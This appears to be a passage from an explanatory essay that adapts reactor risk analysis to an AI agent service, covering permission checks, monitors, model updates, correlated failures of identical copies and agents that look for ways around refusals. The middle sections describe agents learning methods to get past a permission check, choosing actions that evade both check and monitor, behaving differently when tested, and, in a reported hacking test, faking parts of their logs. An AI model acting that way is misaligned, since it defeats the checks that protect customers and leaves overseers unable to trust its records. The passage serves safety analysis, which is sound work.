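Unlike the permission check, the monitor is not a conventional system. A company that took the regulators' sentence literally would give the monitor no credit and report six uncontained events a year, 20 times the original figure. It could then add a conventional safeguard, such as a backup, and give credit to that. If the backup fails to restore the data 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, the company would expect to lose data permanently 0.3 times a year without relying on the monitor. However, a backup would not help if the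 agent had sent a customer's records to a stranger.

### Changing models and identical copies

A reactor keeps roughly the same equipment for decades, while an AI company may replace its model several times a year. The regulators warned that evidence of an AI system's past performance can quickly become obsolete. Replacing the model affects some of the index's inputs more than others. The permission check works the same way whichever model sends the request, so its drill results remain useful if the new model attempts similar actions. The number of attempts and the monitor's miss rate depend on the model. The monitor may need new tests even if the company hasn't changed it, because a new model's reasoning may reveal less, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

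Frequent updates are much less of a problem here than for Waymo's count of serious crashes, because the company can recount attempts within a month and repeat the drills in about a day. The company should reset its estimates after each update but keep the same limit. Suppose it raised an alarm only when attempts were 50% above the previous model's rate. If each new model made 20% more attempts than the last, six updates would roughly triple the rate without an alarm. A fixed limit of one uncontained event every two years would catch this increase.

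Identical copies are a more serious difficulty because they can fail together, and the index, as an average, doesn't show whether they do. An expected 0.3 events a year could mean one customer affected about every three years, or 300 customers affected on the same day once in a thousand years. Reactors can also fail together, as the 2003 blackout showed, but they have different owners, staff and equipment, whereas thousands of copies of an agent share one model and perhaps one set of permission rules. The regulators raised the same concern about a single AI system installed at several reactors.

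A company could report a second figure alongside the index, such as the largest number of customers that a single faulty rule could affect. Releasing updates to 1% of customers first would reduce the number at risk from a new fault, but not from one that has no effect until a particular date or request triggers it. The company would still have no good way to estimate how often the 300-customer event happens, and averaging the event into the index would hide that uncertainty.

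### Agents that look for a way around

Models can often recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so estimating the number of attempts in a laboratory is risky. The index therefore takes that number from live use. In drills of the permission check, engineers send the forbidden action straight to the check without involving the model, so the model's response to being tested can't affect the result. For drills of the monitor, they can use recordings of real tasks.

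This leaves a problem that reactors don't have. A backup generator doesn't look for a way to fail, but an agent that gets a refusal may try something else, and it may learn from each attempt. Suppose that 45 of the 50 monthly attempts are simple mistakes, which the check allows 1% of the time, and that the other five come from agents that have found a method that works half the time. The expected number that get past the check is then

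45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.95 per month

compared with 0.5 before. Even if the monitor still missed only 5%, there would be about 1.8 uncontained events a year, six times the original estimate. The number of attempts in the logs would look normal, or might fall, because an agent with a working method needs fewer tries.

The agents in OpenAI's hacking test searched for ways out and faked parts of their logs, so an index based on accidental attempts would have been badly wrong about them. A company could reduce the error by running drills in which a capable agent tries many times to get past both safeguards. It could then use the failure rate from those drills for any attempt that follows a refusal. It should also keep the logs where the agent can't edit them. These measures would help, but a more capable model might find methods that the drill agent missed. The two safeguards are also least likely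 to fail independently in this case, because an agent that knows about the monitor will look for actions that get past both.

### What the index leaves out

The index covers only one path to harm, in which an agent exceeds its permissions. It doesn't count running a permitted command on the wrong folder as an attempt, and the permission check wouldn't stop the command. If such mistakes destroyed a customer's data once in 100 million tasks, this would happen 1.2 times a year, four times as often as the events in the original index.

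AI can also cause harm indirectly, in ways that people might not think to include in a risk model. The three regulators gave the example of an AI system that advises a nuclear plant on which turbine maintenance it can skip. The system has no direct role in safety, so its owner might leave it out. But less maintenance could cause more unexpected turbine stops, each of which could shut down the reactor and require its safety equipment to operate.

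Reactor models had gaps too, and analysts found many of them by investigating real events. The cloud company can do the same. If the index's estimate of 0.3 uncontained events a year is right, the chance of two or more in one year is only 4%, so two would be a good reason to doubt the estimate. The company could also trace every loss, including those the backup reversed, to see whether it followed the path in the model. If most did not, the model is missing the main danger, even if the engineers measured its inputs carefully.

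A company that doesn't believe the total can still reasonably use the index to decide what to fix first, because a missing path that bypasses both safeguards adds the same amount to every row of the table of improvements and doesn't change their order. But the order depends on shared failures, which determine whether a better monitor is worth the money. The company should therefore run the drill for shared failures before it spends much on the monitor.

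Inspectors would have to look for the missing paths, as they are supposed to at reactors. At Davis-Besse, good ratings led to fewer inspections, so the company should decide how much to inspect regardless of the index. Inspectors would do better to look for conditions that make the mistake easy, such as live and test folders with nearly identical names, than to rely on reading a random sample of tasks. Even a sample of a million tasks would have only a 1% chance of including a failure that happens once in 100 million.
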